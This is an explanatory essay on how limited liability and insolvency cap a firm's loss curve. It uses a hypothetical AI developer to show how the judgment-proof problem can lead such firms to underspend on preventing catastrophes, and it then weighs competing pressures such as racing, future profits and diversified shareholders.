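# How limited liability cuts off a firm's loss curve at insolvency

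## Loss curves, limited liability and insolvency

Limited liability is the rule that shareholders can lose what they invested in a company but do not owe its unpaid debts. Almost every large business operates under it, including AI developers. It matters mainly when a company causes more damage than it can pay for. The company then pays out what it has, the shareholders' stake falls to zero, and the people harmed bear the rest of the loss.

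Companies measure their risks, often with a graph of how likely they are to lose various sums of money. If the graph counts only the company's own losses, it ends at the point where the company runs out of money, even if the harm is greater. Lawyers and economists have argued since at least the 1980s over how much limited liability encourages dangerous risks. The dispute now extends to AI because, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out, the industry itself recognises that advanced AI could cause catastrophes.

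Developer D is a hypothetical company that trains large AI models and sells access to them. It has no debts, and its assets would fetch $10 billion if it had to sell everything.

### Reading a loss exceedance curve

Suppose D's analysts list five things that could go wrong in a year, and estimate the probability of each and the monetary cost of the harm it would do to everyone. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that at most one of them happens in any year.

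| What happens | Cost of the harm | Chance in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' data leaks | $50 million | 10% |
| A faulty product corrupts thousands of firms' accounts | $500 million | 4% |
| Criminals use D's model to shut down a hospital network | $5 billion | 0.8% |
| An attack planned with D's model blacks out a region for weeks | $50 billion | 0.15% |
| A terrorist group uses D's model to start an epidemic | $500 billion | 0.05% |

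A loss exceedance curve shows the yearly probability of losing more than a given amount, with the amount on the horizontal axis and the probability on the vertical axis. The height of D's curve at $1 billion is the total probability of the scenarios that cost more than $1 billion, or 0.8% + 0.15% + 0.05% = 1%. At $10 million, all five scenarios count and the height is 15%. The curve is written P[C > c] in *Quantifying distribution system resilience from utility data* (2024), a study of power cuts, meaning the probability that the cost C exceeds a chosen value c. This probability can never rise as c grows.

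Insurers often express the yearly exceedance probability as a return period, which is its reciprocal. A loss with a yearly exceedance probability of 1/T is a one-in-T-years loss, so D has a 1-in-100-year loss of more than $1 billion. If several accidents can happen in the same year, the analyst has to choose whether to plot the year's largest single loss or its total loss. *NatPar* (2026), a paper on catastrophe modelling, uses separate curves for the two. The curves coincide for D only because of the simplifying assumption.

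Real analysts rarely have five tidy numbers. *MAGIC* (2022) describes a common method from cybersecurity. Experts give each threat a single probability and a range of costs that they are 90% sure contains the true one. A computer then simulates the year many times. Each time, it draws a random cost for every event that occurs, using a distribution fitted to the experts' range, and adds up the costs. The height of the curve at $1 billion is the share of simulated years with a total cost above $1 billion. A typical run might cover 100,000 simulated years, according to *The Elephant in the Risk Governance Room*, an article from ISACA, an association of IT auditors and risk managers. D's epidemic would occur in about 50 of them, if the experts had included it in their list of threats.

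Some published curves can mislead readers because they assume the accident has already happened. In ISACA's example, a ransomware attack has a 60% chance of costing more than $20 million *if it occurs*. The yearly probability would be lower, depending on how often such attacks succeed.

A risk tolerance curve, plotted on the same axes, shows the highest yearly probability an organisation will accept of exceeding each size of loss. The risk is too high wherever the loss curve lies above the tolerance curve. Suppose D's board has chosen the tolerances in the right-hand column.

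| Loss of more than | Height of D's loss curve | Highest chance D accepts |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 15% | 20% |
| $100 million | 5% | 8% |
| $1 billion | 1% | 2% |
| $10 billion | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| $100 billion | 0.05% | 0.01% |

D is within its tolerance at the first three loss sizes but exceeds it at the two largest. The chance of loss is twice what the board accepts at $10 billion and five times what it accepts at $100 billion. D ought to address the blackout and the epidemic. Mullins, in *Inherent and Residual Risk Simulation*, reproduces a model by Douglas Hubbard and Richard Seiersen that draws one loss curve without safeguards and another with them, and compares both with the tolerance curve. D's analysts could do the same for each safeguard they are considering, and continue until the loss curve is below the tolerance curve at every loss size.

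### Whose money is on the axis

The costs in D's table include harm to anybody, whereas companies normally count only the money they would lose themselves. Freund (2024), in *From Measurement to Management*, works through an example of a company with revenue of $4.49 billion. The company sets its appetite for loss at about $5 million, or roughly a thousandth of revenue. Its loss curve shows a 1% chance of losing about $80 million or more. Insurance covers the band from $5 million to $50 million, so the company would pay $35 million of an $80 million loss from its own funds. The calculation covers only the company's finances and does not include harm to people outside it.

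Freund also suggests treating the 1% or 5% point on the curve as the maximum loss for planning. On D's curve, the 1% point is the $5 billion hospital attack. A planner who followed that advice would exclude the blackout and the epidemic before considering insolvency.

*Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, a standard published by the industry consortium The Open Group, says that the size of a loss is "always evaluated from the perspective of the Primary Stakeholder", meaning the party that bears the economic loss. Its example is a payment processor that suffers a data breach. Customers who become victims of fraud lose something, but their losses enter the analysis only when they react, for instance by suing the processor or taking their business elsewhere. The companion standard, *Risk Analysis (O-RA)*, tells analysts to estimate what the organisation loses from these reactions and to leave out the impact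 on the outsiders. This rule is sensible for a security manager deciding how to spend a company's budget, but it works less well for describing the harm the company might do to other people.

The same document distinguishes an organisation's tolerance for loss, which managers choose, from its capacity for loss, which is how much damage it can take "and still remain solvent". Tolerance is often well below capacity, but a curve of the organisation's own monetary losses has to stop at capacity. If a court orders D to pay $50 billion, D still has only $10 billion to lose.

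The losses on a loss curve need not be the company's own. Dam engineers use the same graph with deaths on the horizontal axis. USACE's *Risk Analysis Diagnostics*, part of the manual for software from the US Army Corps of Engineers, gives the example of the probability of losing more than 10 lives, and USACE's *Risk Analysis Results* notes that engineers commonly call the graph an F-N curve. The power-cut study plots customers' losses from outages, although its data came from the utility. More generally, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), safety-critical industries judge a risk by the harm it could do to people, society and infrastructure. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) applies the same approach to AI developers and defines their risk tolerance as the total risk that society is willing to accept. D's table could therefore measure either the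 company's losses or the harm to society, and D would fail its own test if the table measures harm to society but might well pass if it measures only the company's losses.

### What shareholders can lose

Equity, the owners' stake, is what remains of a company's assets after it has paid everything it owes. With $10 billion of assets and no debts, D has $10 billion of equity. Easterbrook and Fischel (1985), in *Limited Liability and the Corporation*, explain the cap with an example. Someone who pays $100 for a share risks only that $100, as does someone who lends the company $100 or sells it $100 of goods on credit. Lenders therefore have limited liability too, but shareholders lose their money first and keep the profits if things go well.

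The company itself has no such protection. D owes every dollar that a court awards against it, up to the value of what it owns. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a form of corporation for AI agents, notes that limited liability "does not mean no liability". Courts also occasionally "pierce the corporate veil" and make shareholders pay a company's debts. Easterbrook and Fischel compare this to lightning, and almost all the cases they know of involve companies with only a few owners, so a small shareholder in a large listed company can mostly ignore the possibility.

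Victims depend on D's ability to pay (E), which is the most that they and creditors could actually collect. For D, E is $10 billion. The stock market might value the company at ten times that because investors expect future profit, but an accident bad enough to ruin the business would eliminate most of that expected profit.

### Who collects when a company fails

A company is insolvent when it cannot pay its debts. Its creditors then collect in a fixed order. Secured creditors, who lent against particular assets such as a data centre, are paid first from the value of those assets. Certain claims that the law favours, including some wages and taxes, come next. General unsecured creditors, such as suppliers and most bondholders, divide what remains in proportion to what the company owes them. Shareholders come last and usually get nothing.

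People injured by the company have no special place in this queue. Hansmann and Kraakman (1991) explain in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* that, under US law at the time, victims of torts (wrongful injuries outside any contract) ranked behind secured creditors, did not hold favoured claims, and shared with the general creditors. A hospital with a judgment against D would rank equally with the firm that cleans D's carpets.

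Suppose the blackout happens and courts hold D liable for all $50 billion. If D has no other debts, it pays its victims $10 billion, or 20 cents for each dollar of harm. Suppose instead that D had raised part of its $10 billion from lenders rather than shareholders, with $4.8 billion in secured loans and $2 billion in unsecured bonds. The secured lenders take their $4.8 billion first. The victims and bondholders, who together are owed $52 billion, share the remaining $5.2 billion and get 10 cents on the dollar. The victims therefore collect $5 billion, half what they would have received if D had no debt.

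Hansmann and Kraakman conclude that owners have a reason to borrow because victims don't rank ahead of lenders. If victims did, lenders would charge for the risk of losing their money to them, and borrowing would lose this advantage. Owners can also escape liability by closing the company early. State law at the time commonly kept shareholders liable for a dissolved company's debts for three to five years, and only up to what they had received from it, but some harms take longer than that to come to light.

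A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. The term can mislead, because such a company may still lose everything it has. D is judgment-proof against the blackout and the epidemic but not against the hospital attack.

### Why the law caps shareholders' losses, and who objects

The usual defence of limited liability begins with the need to raise money from strangers. Most investors in a large company own small pieces of many companies and know little about how any of them is run. Easterbrook and Fischel, building on earlier work by Henry Manne, argue that if each of those pieces put the investor's whole wealth at risk, owning more companies would add to the danger, because any one of them could ruin the investor. Prudent investors would own very few companies and watch them closely. Capital would cost more, and managers would turn down worthwhile projects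 with uncertain results, such as new products.

The other argument for limited liability is that it makes shares easier to trade. If creditors could pursue any shareholder for all of a company's debts, they would go after the rich ones. A share would then be worth less to a wealthy buyer than to a poor one, so it would have no single market price. Shareholders would also have to monitor each other, because every wealthy owner who sold out would leave the rest more exposed. Under limited liability, a share in D is the same asset whoever owns it.

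History suggests that limited liability helps share markets but is not essential to them. Hansmann and Kraakman report that England had almost 1,000 joint stock companies by 1844, some with thousands of shareholders, although incorporation with limited liability became generally available there only after 1855. California made shareholders liable in proportion to their holdings until 1931, and its industry still grew. Hansmann and Kraakman favour a version of proportional liability for accident claims. They admit, however, that such claims rarely reached shareholders at the time and that nobody has measured how well the old system worked.

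The defence of limited liability is strongest when the creditors are lenders. A bank knows that D's shareholders will not cover D's debts, so it charges more interest or writes limits on D's conduct into the loan. Employees and suppliers can also ask for better terms. Easterbrook and Fischel argue that D therefore pays these creditors in advance for the risk they run, so it bears the cost of that risk and has a reason to reduce it.

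None of that works for the patients in the hospital network, who never lent D anything and may not have heard of it. Hansmann and Kraakman object that accident victims cannot check a company's finances before it injures them, or demand payment for the chance that it will be unable to compensate them. The owners alone decide how much property to commit to covering the risks they create. They will tend to take too little care, meaning spending or restraint that makes harm less likely or less severe. Too many companies will also enter dangerous lines of work, because a business can be worth money to its shareholders even when it costs society more than it produces.

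The two groups are not always easy to tell apart. Hansmann and Kraakman would ask whether the injured person could have assessed the risk beforehand and refused to deal. A bank whose lawyers negotiated a contract for D's model probably could have. Someone who downloaded a free chatbot might not have been able to, and the residents of the blacked-out region had no dealings with D. In D's table, most of the people who agreed to anything are in the first two rows, where D can pay in full.

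Easterbrook and Fischel accept the objection in principle. They call the uncompensated risk to accident victims "a real cost of limited liability" and disagree with Hansmann and Kraakman largely about its size. They think insurance reduces it, because managers cannot spread their careers across many companies as investors spread their money. Managers therefore have a reason to keep the company out of bankruptcy by insuring it, sometimes for more than its capital. But Easterbrook and Fischel expect insurers to exclude very large losses, which are the losses at issue for a company like D.

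## The case that insolvency hides catastrophe from the firm

The expected harm from D's five accidents is $390 million a year, the sum of each accident's cost times its probability. D can expect to pay only $85 million of that, because its payments for the blackout and the epidemic stop at $10 billion each. The other $305 million, or 78%, falls on other people, and D's managers leave it out if they weigh safety spending only against D's own losses.

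Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. The argument is strongest if D's managers care only about the shareholders' average profit, D has no insurance, and the courts apply strict liability, which makes D liable for any harm it causes without proof that it was careless. Real companies depart from all three assumptions, but making them isolates the cap's effect.

### Where the firm's own curve stops

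If society loses L in a year and D can pay at most E, D loses the smaller of the two, min(L, E). For any amount below E, D loses more than that amount in exactly the years when society does, so the two exceedance curves coincide. At E, D's curve drops to zero, while society's continues to the right.

The areas under these curves are expected losses. If D numbered its dollars and paid them out in order, it would pay dollar number three billion only if the loss reached $3 billion, and the height of the curve at that point is the probability of that happening. Adding up the probabilities for all of D's dollars gives its expected yearly loss, which is the area under society's curve from zero to E, or ∫ P[L > x] dx for x from 0 to E. The area beyond E is the missing tail, the expected loss that D cannot pay and other people bear.

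### How much of the expected loss is missing

A bigger company and a smoother curve make the rest of the argument easier to follow. Suppose D has grown until E is $100 billion. (What real developers could pay is a separate question.) Each year D has a 5% chance of an accident that costs at least $1 billion, and it has no smaller accidents. Above $1 billion the curve follows a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in the loss divides the probability of exceeding it by the same factor.

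The tail index describes how fast the probability falls as losses grow. With an index of 2, a loss ten times larger is 100 times less likely. With an index of 1 it is ten times less likely, and with an index of 0.5 only about three times. The lower the index, the more of the expected loss comes from extreme events. Finally, suppose that no accident can cost more than $10 trillion, so anything worse counts as $10 trillion. Without a limit, the expected loss would be infinite for an index of 1 or less.

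If x is the loss in billions of dollars and a is the tail index, the height of society's curve between $1 billion and $10 trillion is 0.05/xᵃ. For an index of 1, the area under the curve between two points is 0.05 times the natural logarithm of their ratio:

- Below $1 billion, the curve is flat at 5%, and the area is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, or $50 million.
- From $1 billion to $100 billion, the area is 0.05 × ln 100 = 0.23, or $230 million.
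- From $100 billion to $10 trillion, the loss again grows a hundredfold, and the area is another $230 million.

D expects to lose the first two amounts, $280 million in all. The third amount is the missing tail, and it makes up 45% of the $510 million total.

For an index of 0.5, the area between two points is 0.1 times the difference between their square roots. That gives 0.1 × (10 − 1) = 0.9 up to $100 billion and 0.1 × (100 − 10) = 9 beyond it. For an index of 2, the area is 0.05 times the difference between their reciprocals, which gives 0.0495 up to $100 billion and 0.0005 beyond it. The flat stretch adds 0.05 in both cases.

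| Tail index | Yearly chance of a loss above $100 billion | Society's expected loss | D's expected loss | Missing tail | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0005% | $100 million | $99.5 million | $0.5 million | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0.05% | $510 million | $280 million | $230 million | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | $9.95 billion | $0.95 billion | $9 billion | 90% |

The argument therefore depends heavily on the shape of the tail. D's own losses are an excellent guide to the harm it does if the index is 2, where limited liability hardly matters for a company this rich, but a very poor guide if it is 0.5. D could not easily tell from experience which index applied, because under all three curves it has a billion-dollar accident once every 20 years on average. Even at an index of 0.5, an accident costing more than $10 billion would happen only about once in 63 years.

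*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) argues that the judgment-proof problem is one reason AI developers spend too little on safety. For scale, it cites Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. D could pay 80 cents on the dollar for another Katrina but less than one cent for another such pandemic. These estimates suggest that a limit of $10 trillion is not too high, though they don't show how likely AI is to cause such a disaster.

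### Risk tolerance beyond the limit

Insurers often draw the graph with the return period along the bottom and the loss up the side. With a tail index of 1, D's version would contain these points:

| Return period | Loss to society | Loss to D |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 200 years | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 2,000 years | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| 20,000 years | $1 trillion | $100 billion |
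| 200,000 years | $10 trillion | $100 billion |

D's line rises with society's for the first 2,000 years and then goes flat. D's shareholders lose no more in the last row than in the third, although society loses 100 times as much.

Suppose D's board will accept no more than a 0.01% yearly chance of a loss above $1 trillion. With a tail index of 0.5, the chance that society loses that much is about 0.16%, or 16 times the limit. D itself has no chance of losing that much, so if the board measures only D's own losses, D passes however strict the limit is. A tolerance curve for the company's own losses therefore doesn't limit society's losses above E.

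The board could still set a strict limit on the chance of losing nearly everything. That would be useful, because any accident costing more than $100 billion would count towards the limit, and D would have to make such accidents rarer. But an accident costing $150 billion would count as much as one costing $10 trillion, so D would get no credit for making the worst accidents less bad.

### Two safeguards

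Suppose there is a 0.2% chance each year that criminals use D's model to start an epidemic costing $5 trillion. (This is more likely than on any of the three curves, but it keeps the numbers round.) For $2 billion a year, D could screen its users more thoroughly and halve the chance to 0.1%. The screening would save society 0.1% of $5 trillion, or $5 billion a year, which is well above its cost. But D can lose at most $100 billion, so it would save only 0.1% of that, or $0.1 billion a year. The screening would leave D $1.9 billion a year worse off, and a board that cared only about shareholders would reject it. It would pay for itself only if D had at least $2 trillion to lose.

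D could instead pay for a system that detects outbreaks early. The system would reduce the cost of the epidemic from $5 trillion to $1 trillion, though it would not make an attack less likely. Society would save 0.2% of $4 trillion, or $8 billion a year. D would save nothing, because it loses its whole $100 billion either way.

The cap also affects what D sells. Suppose a new product would bring in $1 billion a year in profit and add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of the epidemic. The extra harm averages $5 billion a year, but D's extra loss averages only $0.1 billion. D would launch the product even if its customers benefited very little from it.

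### What the economic models show

The earliest formal models of the problem include those in Summers's *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983) and Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Shavell writes that a party treats liability above its assets as a penalty "only equal to his assets". Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm therefore behaves as though the harm were $30,000. Shavell's corporate example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant, where an accident could cost billions. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't, and then spend too little on safety.

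In the model, a firm chooses how much to spend on care, x, and more care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). If the harm is H, the best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)H. A firm that can pay only E minimises x + p(x)E instead. Society would want D to keep spending until the last dollar of care prevented one dollar of expected harm. In the epidemic case, D bears only 2% of the cost, so it stops when another dollar would prevent $50 of expected harm. Shavell shows that a firm with few enough assets takes no care, and that under strict liability care increases with the firm's assets.

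The percentage by which D underspends on safety can be smaller than the percentage of the expected loss it ignores. Suppose doubling D's safety budget always halves the chance of an accident. D's best budget for itself is then proportional to the square root of the loss it counts. With a tail index of 0.5, D counts about 10% of the expected loss and spends about 31% of what would be best for society. With an index of 1, it spends about 74%.

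Shavell finds that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, which makes a company liable only if it took less care than the law required. Suppose courts would find D negligent for skipping the $2 billion screening. By paying for it, D would escape liability even if the epidemic happened anyway. The screening would then save D 0.2% of $100 billion, or $0.2 billion a year, which is twice as much as under strict liability but still only a tenth of the cost. D would need $1 trillion at stake to justify buying the screening, compared with $2 trillion under strict liability.

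The cap also weakens a firm's reason to buy insurance, which Easterbrook and Fischel rely on. An insurer that broke even on average would charge D $10 billion a year to cover the whole $5 trillion epidemic. D's own expected loss is $0.2 billion a year, so the other $9.8 billion would cover compensation that D would never have to pay. Shavell shows that a firm in this position would buy no cover if it cared only about its average profit. A cautious firm would also buy none if its assets were below a certain level.

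Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2008) show that a limit on what a company can pay affects its incentives differently from a chance that it will escape being sued, although the early papers treated the two together. If victims could trace only half of D's accidents back to D, D would count half of every loss, large or small, and courts could correct for that by doubling the damages. Doubling a $5 trillion judgment against D would not change its incentives, because the original judgment would already take everything D has.

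### Shares as options

Financial economists reached a similar result by studying debt. A call option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a fixed price. Shareholders of a company with debt are in much the same position, because they can either repay the lenders and keep the company's assets or walk away and leave the assets to the lenders. Merton (1973) used this idea to develop a method of valuing debt in *On the pricing of corporate debt*. In an interview for CFA Magazine's *Model Mind* (2004), Merton calls the shares of an indebted company and a call option "isomorphic", a mathematical term for having the same structure.

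A company's lenders have in effect sold its shareholders a put option, which is the right to sell something at a fixed price. O'Reilly's *Static Structural Models*, a textbook chapter on Merton's model, treats a risky bond as a combination of a safe bond and a put option on the company's assets. The shareholders hold the put because they can hand over the assets instead of repaying the debt.

A court judgment is also a debt. If D owes victims $5 trillion, it can hand over $100 billion, and its shareholders avoid the other $4.9 trillion. The missing tail is the shareholders' average yearly payoff from this option. Unlike lenders, the victims of an epidemic aren't compensated for providing it.

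Options become more valuable when the outcome is more uncertain, because the holder gets the gains and can walk away from the losses. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, use this to explain why owners of an indebted company may prefer risky plans, a problem now known as risk-shifting. Suppose a company owes $80 billion and has two plans. The first would leave it with $100 billion for certain, and the second with either $150 billion or $30 billion, with equal probability. The second plan yields only $90 billion on average, but shareholders prefer it because they would get an average of $35 billion, compared with $20 billion from the first. The lenders' average return falls from $80 billion to $55 billion.

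D could do the same thing to accident victims. If D redesigned its model to replace a 1% yearly chance of a $50 billion accident with a 0.1% yearly chance of a $5 trillion accident, society's expected loss would rise from $0.5 billion a year to $5 billion. D's own expected loss would fall from $0.5 billion a year to $0.1 billion, so the redesign would count as a safety improvement if judged by D's losses alone.

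### Preventing accidents and limiting the damage

The early models assumed that care makes accidents less likely but leaves their cost unchanged. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, also consider care that makes accidents less severe. They find that a company in D's position takes either the ideal amount of such care or none. If the damage would still exceed what the company can pay, reducing it saves the company no money. The company has a reason to act only if it can bring the damage below that amount, and then it bears the full cost of the remaining harm.

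Suppose the early-warning system could reduce losses from the epidemic from $5 trillion to $50 billion. D would then survive, and would save 0.2% of $50 billion, or $0.1 billion a year. Society would gain $9.9 billion a year. If the system cost between $0.1 billion and $9.9 billion a year, it would therefore be worth buying for society, but D would not pay for it.

Many companies can both make an accident less likely and reduce the harm if one happens. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest give the example of a shipowner, who can buy navigation equipment to avoid a wreck and lifeboats to save people if there is one. They show that such a company may skip the lifeboats and overspend on navigation. If D refuses to pay for early warning, an epidemic will cost it $100 billion instead of $50 billion, so it will be willing to pay twice as much for each reduction in the chance of an attack. D could then spend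 more on prevention than it would under the plan that is best for society, which includes early warning, and a regulator who looked only at its prevention budget might think D was unusually careful.

The pattern would be less sharp in practice. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest acknowledge that companies can't fully control the harm, which depends partly on chance. An early-warning system might sometimes keep the damage below $100 billion, so it would have some value to D. It would be worth very little to D for disasters that would cost trillions with or without it.

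### When a company near insolvency takes too much care

The usual prediction is that a company at risk of insolvency takes too little care. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, showed that it may instead take too much when care uses up money that could have gone to victims, as most of a company's care does. Shavell had assumed that care takes effort but does not use up this money.

Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, explain the reason with a simpler model. If a company keeps a dollar instead of spending it on care, and an accident then ruins the company, the dollar goes to victims and other creditors rather than shareholders. So if the chance of a ruinous accident is p, spending the dollar on care costs shareholders only 1 − p dollars on average, and creditors and victims in effect pay the rest. With a 50% chance of ruin, shareholders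 pay 50 cents for each dollar of care.

The company therefore has a reason to spend too little on care, because it ignores harm above its assets, and a reason to spend more, because it gets a discount on care. It follows from Miceli and Segerson's equations that the discount has the larger effect only if the assets left after paying for care are more than 1 − p times the harm, where p is the chance of an accident. If that chance is 50%, a company might take too much care if its remaining assets would cover more than half of the harm. If it is 0.2%, they would have to cover more than 99.8%. At that probability, D, with about $100 billion, might take too much care only if the accident would cost between $100 billion and roughly $100.2 billion.

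The discount makes almost no difference to D's decision about screening. In the 0.1% of years when the epidemic happens despite the screening, victims would collect $2 billion less from D, which saves shareholders an average of $2 million a year. This raises the value of the screening to D from $100 million to $102 million, still far below its $2 billion cost.

The effect is also limited to certain kinds of care. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, show that a company may overspend on making accidents less likely, but never on measures that only make them less severe. In their example, a company has assets of 100 and a 10% chance of an accident. If taking less care raises the harm from 120 to 240, the expected harm doubles from 12 to 24, but the company still expects to pay 10. Victims bear the entire increase, so no discount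 on care can lead the company to overspend on reducing severity. If taking less care instead doubles the chance of an accident and the harm stays at 120, the expected harm again rises from 12 to 24, but the company's expected payment rises from 10 to 20. The company bears most of this increase, so a discount on care can lead it to overspend.

Very poor companies may be unable to use the discount, because they can't spend money they don't have on care. Van 't Veld and Hutchinson (2009), in *Excessive spending by firms to avoid accidents*, conclude that the effect requires "quite specific assumptions" and would probably be small even where those hold. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, following a later comment by Shavell, concludes that the effect would not offset the judgment-proof problem for unlikely catastrophes.

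The same reasoning applies to D's three curves, where the size of the loss varies. If care makes all of D's accidents less likely in the same proportion, D will take too much care only if the missing share of the expected loss is smaller than its yearly chance of ruin. With a tail index of 2, the missing share is 0.5% and the chance of ruin is 0.0005%. With an index of 0.5, the missing share is 90% and the chance of ruin is 0.5%. D takes too little care in both cases, although the shortfall is trivial when the index is 2.

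## The case that other pressures matter more than the cap

The argument so far assumes that D takes care only because accidents could cost it money it already has. In two 2024 papers, including *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Cristian Trout argued that the cap was the main problem with AI developers' incentives. Trout's December 2025 article, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concludes that other distortions matter at least as much and probably more, a result that Trout says "came as a surprise".

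Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI products but did not fund the research. Readers might suspect a conflict of interest because the article recommends compulsory insurance against AI catastrophes. But it finds little reason to require insurance for smaller accidents, the kind AI insurers already cover.

### The $20 billion test

Commercial insurers would cover at most roughly $20 billion for one company. According to Trout, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could almost certainly pay damages of that size. Many AI startups probably couldn't, and Trout was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic. Trout argues that because most of the key companies have so much money, another $20 billion of insurance would barely change how much they have at stake.

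With $100 billion, D would pass this test easily, but it would still leave 90% of the expected harm to other people if its losses had a tail index of 0.5. The test shows that D has enough at stake to care about a $20 billion accident, but it doesn't address accidents that cost trillions. Another $20 billion of insurance would make little difference to those, because it would pay for only 0.4% of a $5 trillion epidemic. Trout has therefore shown that insurance can't do much about the cap at large companies, but hasn't shown that the cap does little harm.

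Trout expects that measures against smaller catastrophes would also reduce the risk of the largest ones. That is plausible for some safeguards, such as screening users, but the cap would still lead D to spend too little on them.

Trout also imagines a law requiring OpenAI and xAI to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times in case of a major accident. Trout's gut feeling is that Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who lead the companies, wouldn't act much differently, which suggests that something besides judgment-proofness drives their decisions.

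Trout is probably right about how Altman and Musk would act, but the judgment-proof argument predicts the same thing. If D had another $80 billion to lose, screening its users would save it $180 million a year instead of $100 million. The screening would still cost $2 billion, so D would still refuse to pay for it. A better thought experiment is to imagine that their shareholders had to pay for all the harm, however large. Altman and Musk would then be less likely to carry on unchanged.

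### Future profits

Trout objects more generally that the standard model leaves out future profits, privileges the company might lose in bankruptcy, and anything its leaders value besides money.

Governments can put a company's future profits at risk even when it could pay its bills. Armour and Gordon (2014), in *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value*, give the example of BP after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The US government hinted that BP might lose its drilling licences, and they think this is why BP agreed to set up a fund to compensate all the victims. By 2013 the disaster had cost the company $42.7 billion. A government might instead rescue a developer it considered essential, and shareholders would then lose less than the standard model predicts.

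Suppose investors value D at $1 trillion because they expect large profits, and an accident that D couldn't pay for would wipe out that value. The screening would then save shareholders 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion a year. That is ten times as much as before but only half of what the screening costs. Future profits raise the cap but don't remove it, because shareholders would lose the same $1 trillion whether the epidemic cost $5 trillion or $50 trillion. But if an accident cost $150 billion, shareholders could lose far more than the victims did, and D might take too much care to avoid it.

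The prospect of future profits can also make a company less careful. Trout describes a 2017 model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a company can fail because of an accident or because it doesn't earn enough. If accidents are the main threat, the company may take more care than is ideal. If poor profits are the main threat, it takes even less care than it would because of the cap alone, since every dollar spent on safety makes commercial failure more likely. Trout thinks many AI startups are in the second position. They lose money quickly and depend on investors who expect rapid growth, so falling behind a competitor probably worries them more than a rare catastrophe does.

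### Racing, copying and optimism

Competition encourages some kinds of safety. If D's model often makes things up, customers will notice and may switch to a rival, so D has a reason to fix the problem whatever the courts do. But customers are unlikely to pay much more for a model that is slightly less likely to help start an epidemic. Trout therefore expects developers competing for market share to neglect research on catastrophes and spend the money on larger models, which reliably perform better.

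As evidence, Trout cites press reports of rushed safety tests and OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on how to control superhuman AI. Trout also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts said safety research should have a higher priority. Fewer chose the strongest answer, "much more", when the survey's examples of safety research included work on biased AI. Trout infers that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. This may well be true, but the cap could explain this neglect as easily as the race could, because D would pay in full for small accidents and only in part for catastrophes.

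Another problem is that rivals can copy safety research. Suppose five developers the size of D each face a 0.2% yearly chance of causing a $5 trillion epidemic, and D could fund research that would halve that chance for all five. Society would save $25 billion a year, but D would save only $0.1 billion.

- If D could charge its rivals everything the research was worth to them, it would gain $0.5 billion a year.
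- If D couldn't charge them but had to pay for all the harm its own model did, it would gain $5 billion.

The cap is therefore a bigger problem than copying for the epidemic. For a $20 billion accident the cap makes no difference, while copying still leads D to ignore four-fifths of the benefit. With five developers, the cap becomes the bigger problem when the loss exceeds $500 billion. Trout's ranking looks right for the losses that the $20 billion test covers and doubtful for much larger ones.

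Developers also share a reputation. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the whole US nuclear power industry faced a backlash, and its companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Trout thinks a similar AI accident could devastate the AI industry. D therefore has a reason to want its rivals to be careful, but it would bear only part of the damage its own carelessness did to the industry.

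Finally, startup founders tend to be optimistic and overconfident. The developer willing to build the most powerful systems fastest is also likely to underestimate the danger most, and catastrophes are too rare to correct the mistake in time. If D's managers thought the epidemic was a tenth as likely as it was, the screening would seem to be worth only $0.5 billion a year even if D had to pay for all the harm, so they would reject it with or without the cap.

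### Shareholders who own the rest of the economy

Most shareholders in a large listed company also own shares in many others, partly because limited liability makes it safe to do so. An epidemic would damage those companies too. Shareholders might therefore want D to take more care than its own losses would justify.

Armour and Gordon developed this argument for banks. In their example, a bank is worth $1 million. Its manager owns half, and diversified shareholders own the other half along with $100 million of shares in other companies. The manager can choose a risky strategy with a 90% chance of earning $333,000 and a 10% chance of destroying the bank. The bank's failure would reduce the value of all other shares by 10%. On average, the manager gains $100,000, while the diversified shareholders gain $100,000 on the bank but lose $1 million on their other shares.

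The same reasoning could make a big difference to D. Suppose all its shareholders are diversified, and a fifth of the cost of any epidemic would fall on their other shares. A $5 trillion epidemic would cost them $1 trillion on those shares and $100 billion on D. The screening would save them $1.1 billion a year, 11 times what it would save D. At $2 billion a year, it would still be too expensive for them, but they would want it if their other shares bore more than 38% of an epidemic's cost.

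Diversified shareholders would also value an early-warning system that cut the cost of the epidemic from $5 trillion to $1 trillion, because it would save them $1.6 billion a year on their other shares, although it would save D nothing. Their losses, unlike D's, keep growing as the disaster gets worse, at least until their other shares are worthless. Diversified ownership is therefore a better answer to the cap than future profits are, provided the owners can influence D.

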